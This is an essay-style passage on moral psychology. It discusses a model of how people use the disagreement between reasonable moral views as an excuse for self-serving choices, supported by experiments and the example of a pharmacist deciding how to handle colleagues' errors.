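Suppose Carl would much rather keep money than give it to a hospice. He believes that a decent person cares at least as much about a pound for the hospice as about a pound for himself, but that decent people differ about risk. A cautious one might value a 50% chance of £10 at £3, and a bold one might value it at £6. If Carl must choose between £4 for himself and £5 for the hospice, he has no excuse to keep the money, so he gives. If the hospice would instead get a 50% chance of £10, he keeps his £4, with the excuse that a decent but cautious person might do the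 same. If he can have that chance himself while the hospice would get a certain £5, he gambles, with the excuse that a decent but bold person might do so too. He has treated the same gamble as worth less than £4 to the hospice and more than £5 to himself.

Ridout applies the model to several older experiments. In one from 1979, people chose whether to watch a film in an empty room or in a room with a person in a wheelchair. They usually avoided the disabled person when the rooms were showing different films, but not when both were showing the same one. In another, people choosing between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job preferred the man, whether he had more education and she had more experience or the reverse. They denied that sex had influenced their choice and cited whichever qualification he had more of.

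Ana's rules leave her open to this. She could report a colleague she disliked at once for a mistake, telling herself that patients come first, but speak quietly to her friend Ben about the same mistake, telling herself that people learn more from kindness. Good pharmacists say both things, so she might never notice that she was protecting Ben. "Don't be terrible" wouldn't rule out either response, since neither is terrible. In terms of the model, many reasonable people fit a vague rule, and one of them will usually agree with her.

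This is a good argument for having a moral theory. If only one ranking of the options seems justifiable to a person, then what she really wants can decide only between options that it ranks equally. A firmly held theory would therefore leave her far fewer excuses, though knowing several theories could give her more. In another experiment, pairs of people earned money by answering questions, each at a randomly assigned rate per correct answer, and one member of each pair then divided the total. Those with low rates and few correct answers tended to favour equal shares, those with high rates and many correct answers tended to favour sharing in proportion to earnings, and those with low rates but many correct answers tended to favour sharing in proportion to correct answers. All three are respectable principles of fairness, and people tended to favour the one that gave them the most money.

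Even someone with only one moral theory has some room to cheat. A utilitarian has to estimate how much good a donation will do, and he can be cautious about the charity's figures but optimistic about what he would achieve with the money himself.

Two of the experiments suggest remedies that don't require a moral theory. In one, joke writers bribed people to pick their joke as the funniest, and the bribes worked only if people saw them before judging the jokes. So Ana could decide how serious an error is before she looks at who made it. In the other, people treated a stranger less fairly when the stranger's chances of a prize were unknown, as if unknown odds were attractive. Those who had just shown, in a separate choice, that they preferred known odds tended not to use this excuse. So Ana could write down how she handled the last few errors and read the list before she handles the next, though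 she is more likely to keep such a list if she already has a slight suspicion that she is being unfair.

These experiments mostly involve strangers and modest sums, and they don't show how often people make excuses when a patient could die. Not everyone needs excuses, either. In Ridout's model, someone who really wanted the hospice to have the money would give it, even if she could find many reasons to keep it.

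### Whom people trust

A moral theory might make other people more willing to rely on Ana even if it didn't make her behave better. Part of her strategy is to be someone colleagues confide in, and the earlier example of the two farmers suggested that people prefer a partner whose principles they can predict.

The psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett (2016) studied a related question in five studies. Participants read about someone who had judged a dilemma in which killing one person would save several others. They thought someone who rejected the killing was more moral and trustworthy than someone who approved of it to save more people. They also trusted the person who rejected it more in games played for money.

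This measures reputation rather than behavior, and a person who refuses to push anyone in front of a trolley may still cheat her friends. It also doesn't compare people who have a moral theory with people who don't. The more trusted person could be a Kantian or someone who thinks killing is terrible and has never asked why, while the less trusted person could be a utilitarian with a complete and consistent theory.

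Ana's veto should therefore not harm her reputation, as long as people can see that she means it. Her flexibility is more of a risk, but she can reduce it by telling Ben, before he confides in her, that she would break her word only if a patient were in danger, and that she would speak to him first.
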